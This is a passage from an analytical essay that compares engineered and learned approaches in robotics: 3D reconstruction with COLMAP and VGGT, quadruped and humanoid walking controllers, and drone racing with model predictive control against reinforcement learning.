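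The transformer also learned much of what the researchers had left out. After training, it represented squares that were close together, or in the same row or column, in similar ways, so it had learned from examples that pictures are two-dimensional. This was practical with 303 million pictures available. For a robot task with a few hundred recordings, it would be strange to use data to learn a fact that an engineer can state in one sentence.

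However, both systems compared were trained networks. The experiment measures the value of one built-in assumption, while a complete engineered system contains many, some much more specific. The result gives little indication of how much data a robot policy would need to overtake the mug pipeline.

### 3D reconstruction

A robot that moves its camera around a room has to work out where the camera was for each picture and how far away everything is. Recovering this from ordinary photographs is called structure from motion, and COLMAP is the most popular program for it. It finds distinctive points, matches them between photographs, estimates the cameras' positions and triangulates the points in 3D. A final step, bundle adjustment, shifts all the cameras *C* and points *X* to minimise

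$$\sum_{i,j} \lVert x_{ij} - \pi(C_i, X_j) \rVert^2$$

Here *x*_ij is where point *j* appears in photograph *i*, and π(*C*_i, *X*_j) is where it should appear according to camera geometry. People worked out that geometry and wrote every step.

In *VGGT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole procedure with a transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. It takes one to hundreds of photographs and outputs the camera parameters and a depth for every pixel in one pass. Its only unusual feature is alternating between comparing parts of the same photograph and comparing parts across all of them. They tested it on ten random photographs per scene from two datasets. The score, from 0 to 100, rises with the share of photograph pairs whose relative camera positions are right, averaged over error limits of up to 30 degrees.

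| Method | RealEstate10K | CO3Dv2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP with learned point matching | 45.2 | 25.3 | about 15 s |
| VGGT | 85.3 | 88.2 | about 0.2 s |
| VGGT, then bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 91.8 | about 1.8 s |

VGGT was trained on CO3Dv2 but not on RealEstate10K, so the first column is the fairer test. The network clearly wins there, but the conditions suit it. Ten random photographs may overlap very little, which hurts methods that rely on matching points, and a limit of 30 degrees allows large errors. The last row shows that the old optimisation step still helped.

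In May 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues published the network's successor in *VGGT-Ω*. They increased the training data from about 2,000 image sequences to 2 million, and the average error in the position of 3D points fell from 0.275 to 0.073. If this follows a power law with no floor, the exponent is about 0.19, and halving the error takes about 37 times as much data. That is even worse than the factor of 16 in the crossover example, although position error isn't the same as failure rate.

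Much of the extra data relied on COLMAP, the method the network is supposed to replace. The team started with about 40 million internet-style videos, discarded most of them as unsuitable, and used COLMAP to compute the camera parameters for the rest. After strict checks, 800,000 sequences remained. Other sequences came from depth sensors and from computer-generated scenes, where the correct answer is known exactly.

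COLMAP is still more precise where conditions are good. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) compares the methods on the ETH3D dataset. COLMAP and a related program, GLOMAP, were the most accurate at strict error limits such as 1 degree or 5 cm, while VGGT-Ω was best at the looser limits of 5 degrees and 10 cm. The networks were far faster but ran out of memory on many scenes on a 40 GB graphics card. In *Genie Sim PanoWorld* (2026), COLMAP's error along the camera's path was at most 0.003, compared with about 0.023 to 0.030 for a network based on VGGT.

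Precision is only part of the comparison, because COLMAP cannot always work out where a photograph was taken. In *A 3D Reconstruction Benchmark for Asset Inspection* (2026), it found a position for only 74% of the photographs on average, while learned methods gave an estimate for every one. The paper notes that COLMAP's accuracy scores probably flatter it, because they exclude the photographs it discarded. Learned methods were also much better at estimating depth.

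Which method a robot should use therefore depends on how much error it can tolerate. If the estimate of a camera's direction is off by one degree, a mug one metre away appears about 1.7 cm from its true position. A gripper might cope with that, but a robot inserting a connector would miss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bundle adjustment can reduce angular errors to a few hundredths of a degree in good conditions, which would place the mug within a millimetre of its true position. They suggest starting bundle adjustment from the network's estimate. *FFVO* (2026), a system for tracking a moving camera, also combines the two approaches. A network estimates short stretches of the path, and a conventional optimiser joins them when the path is a kilometre or longer.

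Neither COLMAP nor VGGT can determine the real size of a scene from photographs alone, because a kitchen and a perfect doll's-house copy of it produce the same pictures. A robot needs distances in metres, so the scale has to come from another source, such as a depth sensor or a known distance between two cameras.

### Whether to keep 3D geometry at all

VGGT removed the hand-written steps but still outputs cameras and depths, quantities that people chose. Vincent Sitzmann, who leads a research group at MIT, would remove those as well. Woods (2026), in *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, quotes his prediction that computer vision "as we know it is about to go away". Sitzmann expects world models, networks that learn to predict how a scene will change, to replace separate tools for tasks such as 3D reconstruction. *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, a blog post that largely agrees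 with him, highlights his claim that even camera poses will disappear. The mug's pose in the engineered pipeline is the same kind of description, so robots would stop using it too.

A vision laboratory at Brown University replied in *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) that 3D structure is a measurable property of the world, not a hand-crafted assumption. Doctors, for example, treat a CT scan as raw data even though software reconstructs it from X-rays. The reply also argues that models learn more per example from 3D data. VGGT and its forerunner DUSt3R trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points, whereas image generators train on billions of pictures.

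These numbers are weak evidence, because the networks do different jobs and a 3D example usually costs more to collect than a photograph. According to the reply itself, better measurements are needed, and VGGT probably benefited from earlier training on ordinary pictures.

Building a fact into a system can save a great deal of data, but it can still become unnecessary, so being true isn't enough reason to build something in. The Vision Transformer did better without being told that pictures are two-dimensional, once it had enough data. MuZero planned just as well in Go without being given the rules. For a robot, the decision depends on how much data it would take to learn geometry from scratch, and whether anyone has that much.

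At present, robot policies seem to do better with some built-in 3D structure. *R3D* (2026) states that policies using only flat images are weak at geometric reasoning and perform poorly from new viewpoints. But it also reports that policies with explicit 3D inputs need a lot of compute to run and can be unstable in training. The paper proposes a 3D policy, so its first criticism may be biased, but its second is less likely to be.

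Several recent systems use geometry without making the robot depend on a 3D reconstruction. *VidAct* (2026) uses 3D information from a simulator to train its policy, which then works from colour images alone. *GeoAlign* (2026) takes geometric features from a pretrained 3D network, so it needs no depth sensor. Wang and colleagues fed the internal features of VGGT-Ω to an existing vision-language-action model and raised its success on the simulated benchmark LIBERO from 97.1% to 98.5%. That roughly halves the failures, but a benchmark where success was already near 100% can't show much about performance in real kitchens.

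This compromise fits a rule in *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, that human knowledge should be a starting point which data can override. A policy that receives geometric features can learn to ignore them, but a planner that receives only a mug's pose can't recover what the pose leaves out, such as how full the mug is.

Sitzmann's alternative isn't ready to control robots. He told Woods that a video model outputs pixels, "and pixels don't control a robot". Current models also don't retain what is out of view. In a simulated Minecraft world, a player who turns away from a mountain may turn back to find it gone. Conventional 3D maps don't have this problem, and Sitzmann expects solving it to take new architectures that keep a consistent internal map. He may be right that such a map will be learned, but it would still have to do what explicit geometry does now.

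### Data, scores and mistakes

Learning had three advantages in all of these fields, and robots have each of them only in part.

Data was abundant in all three fields. Go had a simulator, image recognition had hundreds of millions of labelled pictures, and VGGT-Ω had videos that older software could label. Robot data is scarce, partly because internet videos of people handling mugs don't include the motor commands a robot would need to do the same. The blog post *3D & The Bitter Lesson* similarly says that the end uses of 3D vision, including robotics, lack large, easily accessible datasets.

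Success was also easy to score. The rules of Go decide who has won, and a computer can compare a predicted label or camera position with the correct one. Some robot tasks are almost as easy to score, since a simulator can measure how fast a robot walks and whether it has fallen over. It is much harder to score how well a robot has tidied a kitchen. Sitzmann sees this difficulty as a major obstacle to trial-and-error learning, because physical skills have no equivalent of winning at chess.

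Finally, mistakes during training did no physical damage. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, and its millions of lost games used only electricity and chip time. A real arm that began with random movements would break mugs and possibly itself. Mistakes after training also matter more in robotics. The best Vision Transformer set a record on ImageNet in 2020 while misclassifying more than one image in nine, but few people would accept a robot that dropped mugs that often.

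Image recognition and 3D reconstruction also avoid the compounding errors that affect cloned policies. Robots must deal with the consequences of their errors, as Go programs do, but they lack the millions of self-play games in which Go programs learn to recover.

A sufficiently accurate simulator would give robots most of the advantages that Go programs had, including automatic scoring and failures that cause no damage. Walking is the most promising task to try this on, because the simulator needs to model only the robot's own body and its contact with the ground.

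## Walking robots trained in simulation

A legged robot's controller must set, many times a second, where each foot lands, how long it stays down and how hard it pushes against the ground. Researchers have run both engineered and learned controllers on the same legged robots, which allows unusually direct comparisons between the two approaches.

### How an engineered walking controller works

Kim, Di Carlo and colleagues (2019), in *Highly Dynamic Quadruped Locomotion via Whole-Body Impulse Control and Model Predictive Control*, describe a controller for MIT's Mini-Cheetah, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. It starts from a very simple model of the body, a single rigid lump on weightless legs:

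$$m\ddot{\mathbf{p}} = \sum_i \mathbf{f}_i + m\mathbf{g}, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(\mathbf{I}\boldsymbol{\omega}) = \sum_i \mathbf{r}_i \times \mathbf{f}_i$$

Here *m* is the robot's mass, **p** its position, **g** the acceleration due to gravity, **I** its rotational inertia and **ω** its rate of rotation. The ground exerts a force **f**_i on foot *i*, whose position relative to the centre of mass is **r**_i. The first equation gives the body's acceleration and the second its rotation, so a controller can steer both by choosing the foot forces well.

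A gait scheduler fixes which feet are on the ground at each moment. It needs only two numbers per foot, the point in the cycle at which the foot comes down and how long it stays there. A simple rule then places the next footstep. When the robot isn't turning, the foot lands ahead of the shoulder by

$$\frac{t_{\text{stance}}}{2}\,v + k\,(v - v_{\text{cmd}})$$

where *t*_stance is how long the foot stays down, *v* is the robot's speed, *v*_cmd is the commanded speed, and *k* is a constant that Kim and colleagues set to 0.03. If a foot stays down for 0.1 seconds at 2 m/s, it lands 10 cm ahead. If the robot is also going 0.5 m/s too fast, the rule adds 1.5 cm, which slows it down.

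Model predictive control then chooses the forces. It predicts the lump's motion over one gait cycle and finds the forces that minimise

$$\sum_k \lVert \mathbf{x}_{k+1} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{ref}}_{k+1} \rVert_Q + \lVert \mathbf{f}_k \rVert_R$$

where **x** is the predicted position, orientation and velocity, **x**^ref is what the operator commanded, and the weights *Q* and *R* set the balance between accuracy and effort. The feet can push on the ground but can't pull, and friction limits their sideways force. The robot solves this problem again about 30 times a second, using fresh measurements.

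The planner models the robot as a single lump with no joints, so a second program, the whole-body controller, calculates the motor torques. This controller uses a full model of the body and legs and runs 500 times a second. It adjusts the planned forces while swinging the legs that are off the ground and steadying the body. Proportional-derivative (PD) control loops at the joints run even faster.

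With this controller, Mini-Cheetah trotted stably at 3.7 m/s, up from 2.45 m/s with model predictive control alone. It briefly reached 4 m/s and then fell. The commanded hip torque peaked at 25.5 newton-metres in this test, but the motors can deliver only 17, so they probably limited the robot as much as the software did.

### Where such controllers break down

The optimisation has to finish in about a thirtieth of a second on a low-power onboard computer, so Kim and colleagues simplified the physics. They assumed that the body stays nearly level, tips slowly and keeps close to the commanded path. Mini-Cheetah coped with wet grass and gravel, so the controller can tolerate some error in these assumptions. But if a foot catches on a root, several of the assumptions can fail at once, and the gait schedule is wrong as well.

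Engineers have dealt with rough ground by making controllers more complex. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes controllers that detect slips and contacts using hand-tuned thresholds, then trigger a reflex through a state machine, a set of rules for switching between behaviours. Detection becomes erratic in mud, snow and vegetation, and every new situation requires more rules. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that trained engineers spend months designing and tuning such a controller for each new robot, or even each new manoeuvre.

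Both papers promote a learned alternative, but Boston Dynamics, which relied on engineered control for years, gives a similar account. Its *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that the company's legged robots have historically used model predictive control, which works well when the model behaves like the physical system. The company's four-legged Spot robots have walked over 250,000 km in total, presumably much of it under engineered control, so these methods can be good enough for a commercial product.

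### Training a walking policy

The learned approach also needs a physics model, but uses it to simulate practice. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, on one graphics card. Fifty times a second, a network receives the body's velocity and tilt, the joint angles and velocities, its own previous output and 108 measurements of the surrounding ground. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a PD controller converts the targets into torques.

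The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main one is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{v}^{*} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}{0.25}\right)$$

where **v**\* is the commanded horizontal velocity and **v** the actual one. A robot at exactly the right velocity scores 1, and a robot that is 0.5 m/s off scores 0.37. Other terms penalise bouncing, high torques, jerky commands and collisions. One rewards longer steps, because they look better.

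The copies start on easy ground. A robot that walks off its 8-metre square moves to a harder one next time, and a robot that covers less than half the required distance moves back to an easier one. On stairs, the step height increases from 5 cm at the easiest level to 20 cm at the hardest. After every 24 time steps, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the network to make the more successful actions more likely. Training consists of 1,500 of these updates and takes less than 20 minutes. In total, the robots complete 147 million time steps, equivalent to about 34 days of walking by one robot.

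The next stage is simulation-to-reality transfer, running the trained policy on a physical robot. Simulators are always somewhat wrong, so Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a different friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, shoved it every ten seconds and added noise to its sensors. This technique is called domain randomisation. A policy that works across thousands of slightly different simulations is more likely to work in the real world, where nobody knows the exact friction.

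The policy climbed real stairs without further training. But errors in the robot's terrain map made it less robust than in simulation, mainly at high speeds, so the researchers capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s. They also found that adding parallel copies of the simulated robot sped up training much less beyond about 4,000 copies. With the total amount of data per update held constant, too many copies made the policy worse because each contributed too short a stretch of walking.

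### ANYmal against its engineered controllers

ANYmal had learned to walk in simulation two years earlier, but only after Hwangbo and colleagues found a way to model its motors. Each motor drives its joint through a spring, and the delays and friction are very hard to describe with equations. The team tuned an analytical model for more than a week, but the robot fell before completing a single step when it ran policies trained with that model. They then trained a small network to predict torque from recent joint errors and velocities, using less than four minutes of measurements from the real robot. Policies trained with this network in the simulator worked.

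Hwangbo and colleagues compared their policy with the best existing controller for ANYmal. Dario Bellicoso, one of that controller's designers, co-wrote the paper, so the controller was probably not badly tuned. A year later, Lee and colleagues compared a new policy with an engineered controller on rough ground in a forest.

| Test on the physical robot | Engineered | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed error, random commands (2019) | 0.231 m/s | 0.143 m/s |
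| Average mechanical power, same test (2019) | 97.3 W | 78.1 W |
| Top speed (2019) | 1.2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Speed on moss (2020) | 0.199 m/s | 0.452 m/s |
| Speed in mud (2020) | 0.197 m/s | 0.338 m/s |
| Speed in vegetation (2020) | failed | 0.248 m/s |

The learned policy's power advantage in 2019 depends on which of the engineered controller's gaits it is compared with. The controller's most efficient gait used about as much power as the policy but couldn't reach 1 m/s. The forest results probably understate the difference in speed, because they count the engineered controller's speed only while it was walking successfully, and a person had to reset it after falls.

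Hwangbo and colleagues also trained a policy to get up after a fall, which is very hard to plan because almost any part of the body may touch the ground. It succeeded from all nine poses they tried. Tuning the reward took about two days for walking and a week for getting up.

The 2020 policy used no cameras, so its only information about the ground came from the robot's joints and an inertial sensor. Training it directly by reinforcement learning failed. Lee and colleagues instead trained a "teacher" network that received the exact shape and friction of the simulated ground, then trained a "student" network to copy the teacher without this information. They used DAgger with the teacher as the expert, so the corrections required computation instead of people's time.

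Although the policy was trained only on rigid simulated ground, it walked through mud and snow. It also learned to lift a trapped foot over an obstacle, a reflex that engineers usually program by hand. In an underground DARPA competition, the policy replaced the team's engineered controller and completed four 60-minute missions without a failure.

In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added terrain sensing and trained the policy to fall back on touch when the sensor data was misleading. ANYmal then completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes without falling, close to a hiking planner's estimate of 76 minutes for a person. It could climb 30.5 cm steps. The comparison this time was with another learned controller, the 2020 policy, which began to fail at 20 cm.

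That became common as the field moved on, so it is hard to tell how good engineered controllers might be today with another six years of work. Learned controllers have kept improving. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports one policy that handles stairs, gaps, hurdles and fallen branches, and reaches up to 6 m/s during drops.

### Scaling up on humanoids

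ANYmal's policies were small, and Hwangbo and colleagues trained theirs on an ordinary personal computer. In *SONIC*, a study from the chip company NVIDIA, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked whether humanoid control would improve with much more data and computation. They saw the reward as the main obstacle, because a reward for walking forwards is little help with dancing or crawling, so someone has to write a new one for each skill. They instead used a single task, copying recorded human movement. The reward measures how closely a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid matches a person's pose from moment to moment.

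Like internet videos, motion recordings contain no motor commands. In SONIC, reinforcement learning in the simulator finds commands that reproduce the recorded movements without making the robot fall. People still had to perform for hundreds of hours to make the recordings, but nobody had to steer a robot.

The full training run used 611 hours of movement, or more than 100 million frames, and ran on 128 GPUs for a week, about 21,000 GPU hours. Luo and colleagues also trained versions with as few as 4 million frames, 1.2 million parameters or 2,000 GPU hours. Success rose with data, network size and compute. On kinds of movement absent from the training data, the smallest network succeeded in 98.0% of simulated trials and the largest, with 42 million parameters, in 99.6%.

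A network 35 times as large failed a fifth as often, with a trial counted as a failure only when the height of the body, a hand or a foot was more than 25 cm off. But its average position error fell by only 14%, from 27.7 mm to 23.8 mm. Scale improved reliability much more than precision here, so the exponent in a crossover forecast depends heavily on what counts as failure.

On the physical robot, SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements. In simulated walking and running at commanded speeds up to 5 m/s, it stayed upright in 98.5% of runs, compared with 43.0% for OpenHomie, a policy trained specifically for walking. OpenHomie is also learned, so this result favours broad training over narrow training but does not show how SONIC compares with engineered controllers.

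The robot company Figure used a similar method to replace an engineered controller. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes System 0, a network of 10 million parameters that handles balance and walking and issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it on over 1,000 hours of human motion in more than 200,000 parallel simulations, and says it replaces 109,504 lines of C++ code. The announcement reports no side-by-side test of the old and new controllers.

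System 0 is the lowest of Helix 02's three layers. Above it, System 1 turns camera images and touch readings into joint targets, and System 2 interprets scenes and instructions. People chose the boundaries between these layers, so Helix 02 is a modular system with learned parts, although Figure calls it a single neural system.

### Boston Dynamics changes its methods

Boston Dynamics is an informative case because its engineered controllers were already among the best. *Reinforcement Learning with Spot* reports that release 4.0 of the Spot robot's software combined reinforcement learning with model predictive control. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) went further with an end-to-end policy that ran at over 5.2 m/s, more than triple the default controller's maximum speed. That maximum may well be cautious because Spot is a commercial product, so the ratio probably exaggerates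 the advantage of learning.

Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, became famous for parkour. Miki and colleagues describe its method as following a motion planned in advance and optimising it during the run using laser measurements. In February 2025, Boston Dynamics announced a partnership to develop reinforcement learning for Atlas. That August, Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics showed Atlas walking and handling objects under a learned policy. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing* explains that people recorded the training demonstrations by steering Atlas through its model predictive controller, so the engineered controller helped produce data for the learned policy, much as COLMAP labelled videos for VGGT-Ω.

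Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was using reinforcement learning for Atlas's complex tasks. An article in The Robot Report by Agility Robotics, another humanoid maker, says reinforcement learning is quickly becoming the dominant way to control humanoids and takes far less expertise and effort to get working than model-based control. Companies can have commercial reasons to advertise learning, but needing less expertise and effort is a practical advantage even when the two methods perform equally well.

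### Training on many bodies

A walking policy usually works on only one robot. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) examines whether training a policy on more bodies helps it control a new one. The researchers generated about 1,000 simulated humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots with different limb lengths, knees and joint limits. They trained an expert policy for each by reinforcement learning, using over 2 trillion simulated steps in total. They then trained one network to imitate the experts, giving it a description of the body it was controlling.

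Performance on unseen robot bodies rose with the number of training bodies. It levelled off at around 100 bodies for quadrupeds and six-legged robots, but for humanoids, which are less stable, it was still rising at the largest number tested. Collecting more data from only 5% of the bodies soon stopped helping. This supports Aude Billard's argument at ICRA that new information matters more than quantity.

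The final policy controlled two physical robots that were not in its training set, the Unitree Go2 quadruped and the H1 humanoid, though it worked less well on the H1. It also produced a stable limp when the researchers restricted one of the Go2's knees. The simulated training used only flat ground, so it's unclear whether a general policy could match a specialised one on mountainous terrain.

Engineered controllers can also transfer between bodies. Kim and colleagues expected to move theirs to the larger Cheetah 3 by changing only the robot's measurements. Learning may therefore have less of an advantage when transferring controllers between similar quadrupeds than between robots with two, four and six legs.

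### Why more computation helped

Walking satisfies the fourth premise, that computation can substitute for robot data, because more graphics cards can generate more simulated practice. Racing drones can train in much the same way.

People understood the physics of walking well enough to write a good simulator, but they knew much less about how to write a good controller. The equations of motion don't specify how to move 12 joints when a foot slips. The success of learning over engineering at this task can therefore fit Danilo Rezende's version of the bitter lesson, that it applies mostly where human knowledge is weak.

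Both methods use rigid-body physics, but at different times. Model predictive control has to solve its equations while the robot is moving, so it simplifies them. Reinforcement learning does most of its computation beforehand and can use a fuller model that includes the motors. Hwangbo and colleagues' finished policy needed only 25 microseconds per decision. Faster onboard chips should let engineered controllers use fuller models too, but none of these studies measured how much that would narrow the gap.

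A robot's limbs are also close to rigid, engineers know their shapes and masses, and the feet touch the ground at a few places, so simulators model walking fairly well. SONIC's average error at the feet still rose from 29.0 mm in simulation to 53.7 mm on the physical robot, while its upper-body error hardly changed. A walking robot can often correct a misplaced foot on its next step, whereas a gripper that misses a small part by the same distance fails to grasp it.

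### The engineering that remains

People still design much of a learned walking system. They build the simulator, write the reward and choose the sequence of terrains. They also decide how widely to vary friction and mass, measure or model the motors, and tune the PD controllers that track the network's output. SONIC replaced separate rewards for each behaviour with recordings of human movement, but it kept randomisation ranges, PD control at every joint and penalties for jerky motion.

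The results depend on some of this engineering work. Without the learned motor model, the 2019 policies couldn't take a step. Rudin and colleagues had to add a reward for standing on one foot to get the two-legged robot Cassie to walk. In simulation, their ANYmal policies often dragged a leg or held the body at an odd height until the researchers adjusted the reward weights.

Other parts have proved unnecessary. The 2020 policy adjusted a hand-designed stepping motion whose frequency came from a conventional controller. Rudin and colleagues removed this motion a year later. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) removed every explicit gait preference from the reward. They kept a reward for the task, minimised energy and imposed the robot's operating limits as constraints. Compared with a conventional complex reward, this cut the energy cost of transport by 56% and violations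 of the limits by 96%, with similar performance on rough terrain. This is good evidence for Sutton's third premise, that built-in knowledge can eventually become a hindrance, though people also chose to include energy use and safe limits.

Designed gaits remain useful when people want to control how a robot moves. Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, combined reinforcement learning with networks of oscillators to produce 11 specified gaits. Each outperformed the other ten for some combination of terrain, speed and performance measure. The oscillators let them compare gaits that an unconstrained policy might never have used. Rudin and colleagues' policies, for example, always ended up trotting.

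Brooks's standard counts the human ingenuity a method needs as well as its computation, so it counts the remaining engineering. That engineering still seems to take much less work than the old approach, at least for ANYmal, where a few days of reward tuning replaced months of controller design. Much of it is also reusable. Rudin and colleagues retrained their policy for another version of ANYmal, and for one carrying an arm, without changing the reward or the training settings. The simulator takes the most work to build, but thousands of researchers can share it, and it contains no instructions for walking. The remaining engineering is therefore evidence against the idea that robots can learn to walk without human knowledge, but not against Sutton's claim that general methods overtake controllers designed for one task.

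## Drone racing by learned and by optimal control

The studies of walking robots compared whole systems, which makes it hard to tell why the learned ones performed better. Drone racing allows a more controlled comparison. Engineers understand the physics of a four-propeller drone fairly well, both methods can fly the same drone around the same track, and lap times and crashes measure performance.

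A drone has to pass through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as it can. In most of these experiments, the controller commands the total thrust and the rates of rotation about three axes, the same four quantities a human pilot commands. A conventional low-level controller turns these commands into motor signals.

### Tracking a planned trajectory

The engineered approach is optimal control, which uses a physics model to find the commands that minimise a chosen quantity, in racing naturally the lap time. But minimising lap time with a full model of the drone takes hours, partly because the optimiser must also calculate when the drone should reach each gate. Engineers therefore use a planner before the flight to compute a time-optimal trajectory, which specifies the drone's position, speed and orientation at every moment. During the flight, model predictive control keeps the drone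 as close to this trajectory as possible.

Contouring control is less rigid. As *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) explains, it needs only a path through space, without a timetable. The controller chooses its own speed by repeatedly minimising

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \big( \lVert \mathbf{e}_k \rVert_Q + \lVert \boldsymbol{\omega}_k \rVert_R \big) - \rho\,\theta_N$$

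where **e**_k is the distance from the path at step *k*, **ω**_k is the rate of rotation, and θ_N is how far along the path the drone will be at the end of the prediction. The weight ρ sets how much accuracy the controller gives up for speed.

### Rewarding progress through the gates

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared both methods with a trained network that follows no path at all. Its reward at each step is

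$$r_k = \lVert \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{p}_{k-1} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{p}_k \rVert - 0.01\,\lVert \boldsymbol{\omega}_k \rVert$$

where **g** is the centre of the next gate and **p**_k is the drone's position. A drone that flies straight at a gate at 20 m/s, with 100 steps a second, earns 0.2 per step. A collision costs 10 and finishing the race earns 10. The rewards for approaching a gate add up to the same total however long the drone takes, but reinforcement learning gives later rewards less weight, so faster flights score higher.

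The network has two layers of 256 nodes. It receives the drone's velocity, its orientation, and the positions of the corners of the next two gates, and it outputs thrust and rotation rates. Training took minutes on an ordinary workstation and used hundreds of simulated drones with randomly varied drag and thrust.

All three controllers used the same simple physics model, either for training or for optimisation. Song and colleagues tested them in a simulator with that model, in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a physical drone. Each simulator test started from 50 random positions. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

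| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

When its model of the drone was nearly accurate, optimal control was faster than learned control, but it still often crashed because the simple simulator included a control delay and random changes to thrust and drag. The physical drone crashed immediately after launch when it used trajectory tracking.

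The engineered methods can fly the real drone reliably at reduced speed. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which trajectory tracking with capped thrust completed every run at 6.12 seconds a lap. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. The learned policy's lap times were about 8 to 13% shorter than these, but it sometimes crashed.

### A better objective or a better optimiser

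The learned policy might have won because reinforcement learning finds better solutions, or because the policy was trained to solve a more useful problem. Song and colleagues tested these explanations separately.

Researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a network to follow the time-optimal trajectory, with the same cost as model predictive control. The network followed it less accurately than model predictive control did, so reinforcement learning was the worse optimiser. Both failed in the realistic simulator. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one network to track the trajectory and another to make progress through the gates, without randomising the physics for either. In the realistic simulator, the tracking network failed and the gate-progress network passed every gate. They concluded that the learned policy's advantage came from its objective.

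A time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust throughout, so a drone that falls slightly behind has none to spare for catching up. The tracking controller still steers toward the position scheduled for that moment, and may cut a corner and hit a gate. Because planning is separate from tracking, the controller doesn't take into account that hitting a gate ends the race while a small delay does not. The gate-progress reward includes no schedule, so a policy trained on it can continue from wherever the drone is.

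### Improving the engineered controller

If the objective explains the result, optimal control should improve when given the same objective. Song and colleagues didn't test this, because conventional solvers can't optimise the gate-progress objective. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, used a sampling method instead. At every step, their controller simulates thousands of random variations on its current plan and averages them, weighting the best most heavily.

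The resulting controller was competitive with a conventional contouring controller but no faster overall. In simulation, it took 17.16 seconds to fly three laps of the hardest track, and the contouring controller took 17.10. On a small physical track, it was slower, at 6.56 seconds to 5.84, but passed the gates more accurately. The drone's onboard computer could handle only a quarter as many simulated variations as the desktop computer, which probably hurt the new controller's performance.

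The controller also plans only 0.6 seconds ahead, about 12 metres at 20 m/s, which may be too short to choose a line through one gate that suits the next. Training a network takes much later rewards into account, and a precomputed trajectory partly compensates for a controller's short horizon. The same objective can therefore be less useful for short-horizon planning than for training a network.

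Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), working in Zurich as Song and colleagues had, made a more successful attempt in *MPCC++*. They kept contouring control, but instead of relying on its cost function to keep the drone away from the gate frames, they added a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate, with a steep penalty for leaving it. They also corrected the aerodynamic model with data from real flights and automatically tuned the controller's eight remaining parameters over 600 simulated runs, mainly to minimise lap time.

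On the same track and type of drone, the improved controller averaged 5.38 seconds a lap and never crashed. The learned policy's published results were 5.35 seconds a lap and an 85% success rate. The older contouring controller, with the same automatic tuning, averaged 5.67 seconds and succeeded only 59% of the time. Most of the improvement seems to come from the tunnel, since without the aerodynamic correction the improved controller still averaged 5.41 seconds and never crashed. The test had only ten runs of three laps, so it doesn't establish that optimal control is safer.

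This result supports part of the explanation in terms of objectives. The tunnel represents what causes a crash, and the tuning uses lap time directly, so both bring the controller's objective closer to that of the race. But the result counts against the stronger claim that separating planning from control inherently limits performance, because the new controller still follows a reference path. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as outperforming state-of-the-art model predictive control at the limit of handling, but that is no longer clearly true of lap times, at least on this track.

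Unequal tuning may have exaggerated the gap in other comparisons too. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, studied drones following set trajectories, an easier problem than racing. In earlier studies, learned controllers often had training on the test task or information about the upcoming trajectory that engineered controllers lacked. When Kunapuli and colleagues gave both kinds of controller the same objective, data and information, the gap shrank considerably. The engineered controller was more accurate once it had settled onto a trajectory, while the learned one was better at recovering from disturbances and at agile flight.

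The learned approach still has a practical advantage. Krinner and colleagues acknowledge that their controller takes considerable engineering, including work to handle delays, solver failures and the time limit for each calculation. They ran it on a computer off the drone, whereas a small network needs very little computation in flight.

### Swift against human champions

Song and colleagues' policy also outraced three professional pilots, but 36 cameras around the arena measured its position almost perfectly. Swift, described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), used only onboard sensors and computers during its races. It raced the same three pilots, who had a week to practise on a seven-gate track.

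Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its best time was half a second faster than the best human time. Of its ten defeats, four followed collisions with the opponent, four followed collisions with a gate, and two were because it was slower. Swift had a reaction delay of about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and could measure its own acceleration. The pilots' cameras had four times the frame rate of Swift's.

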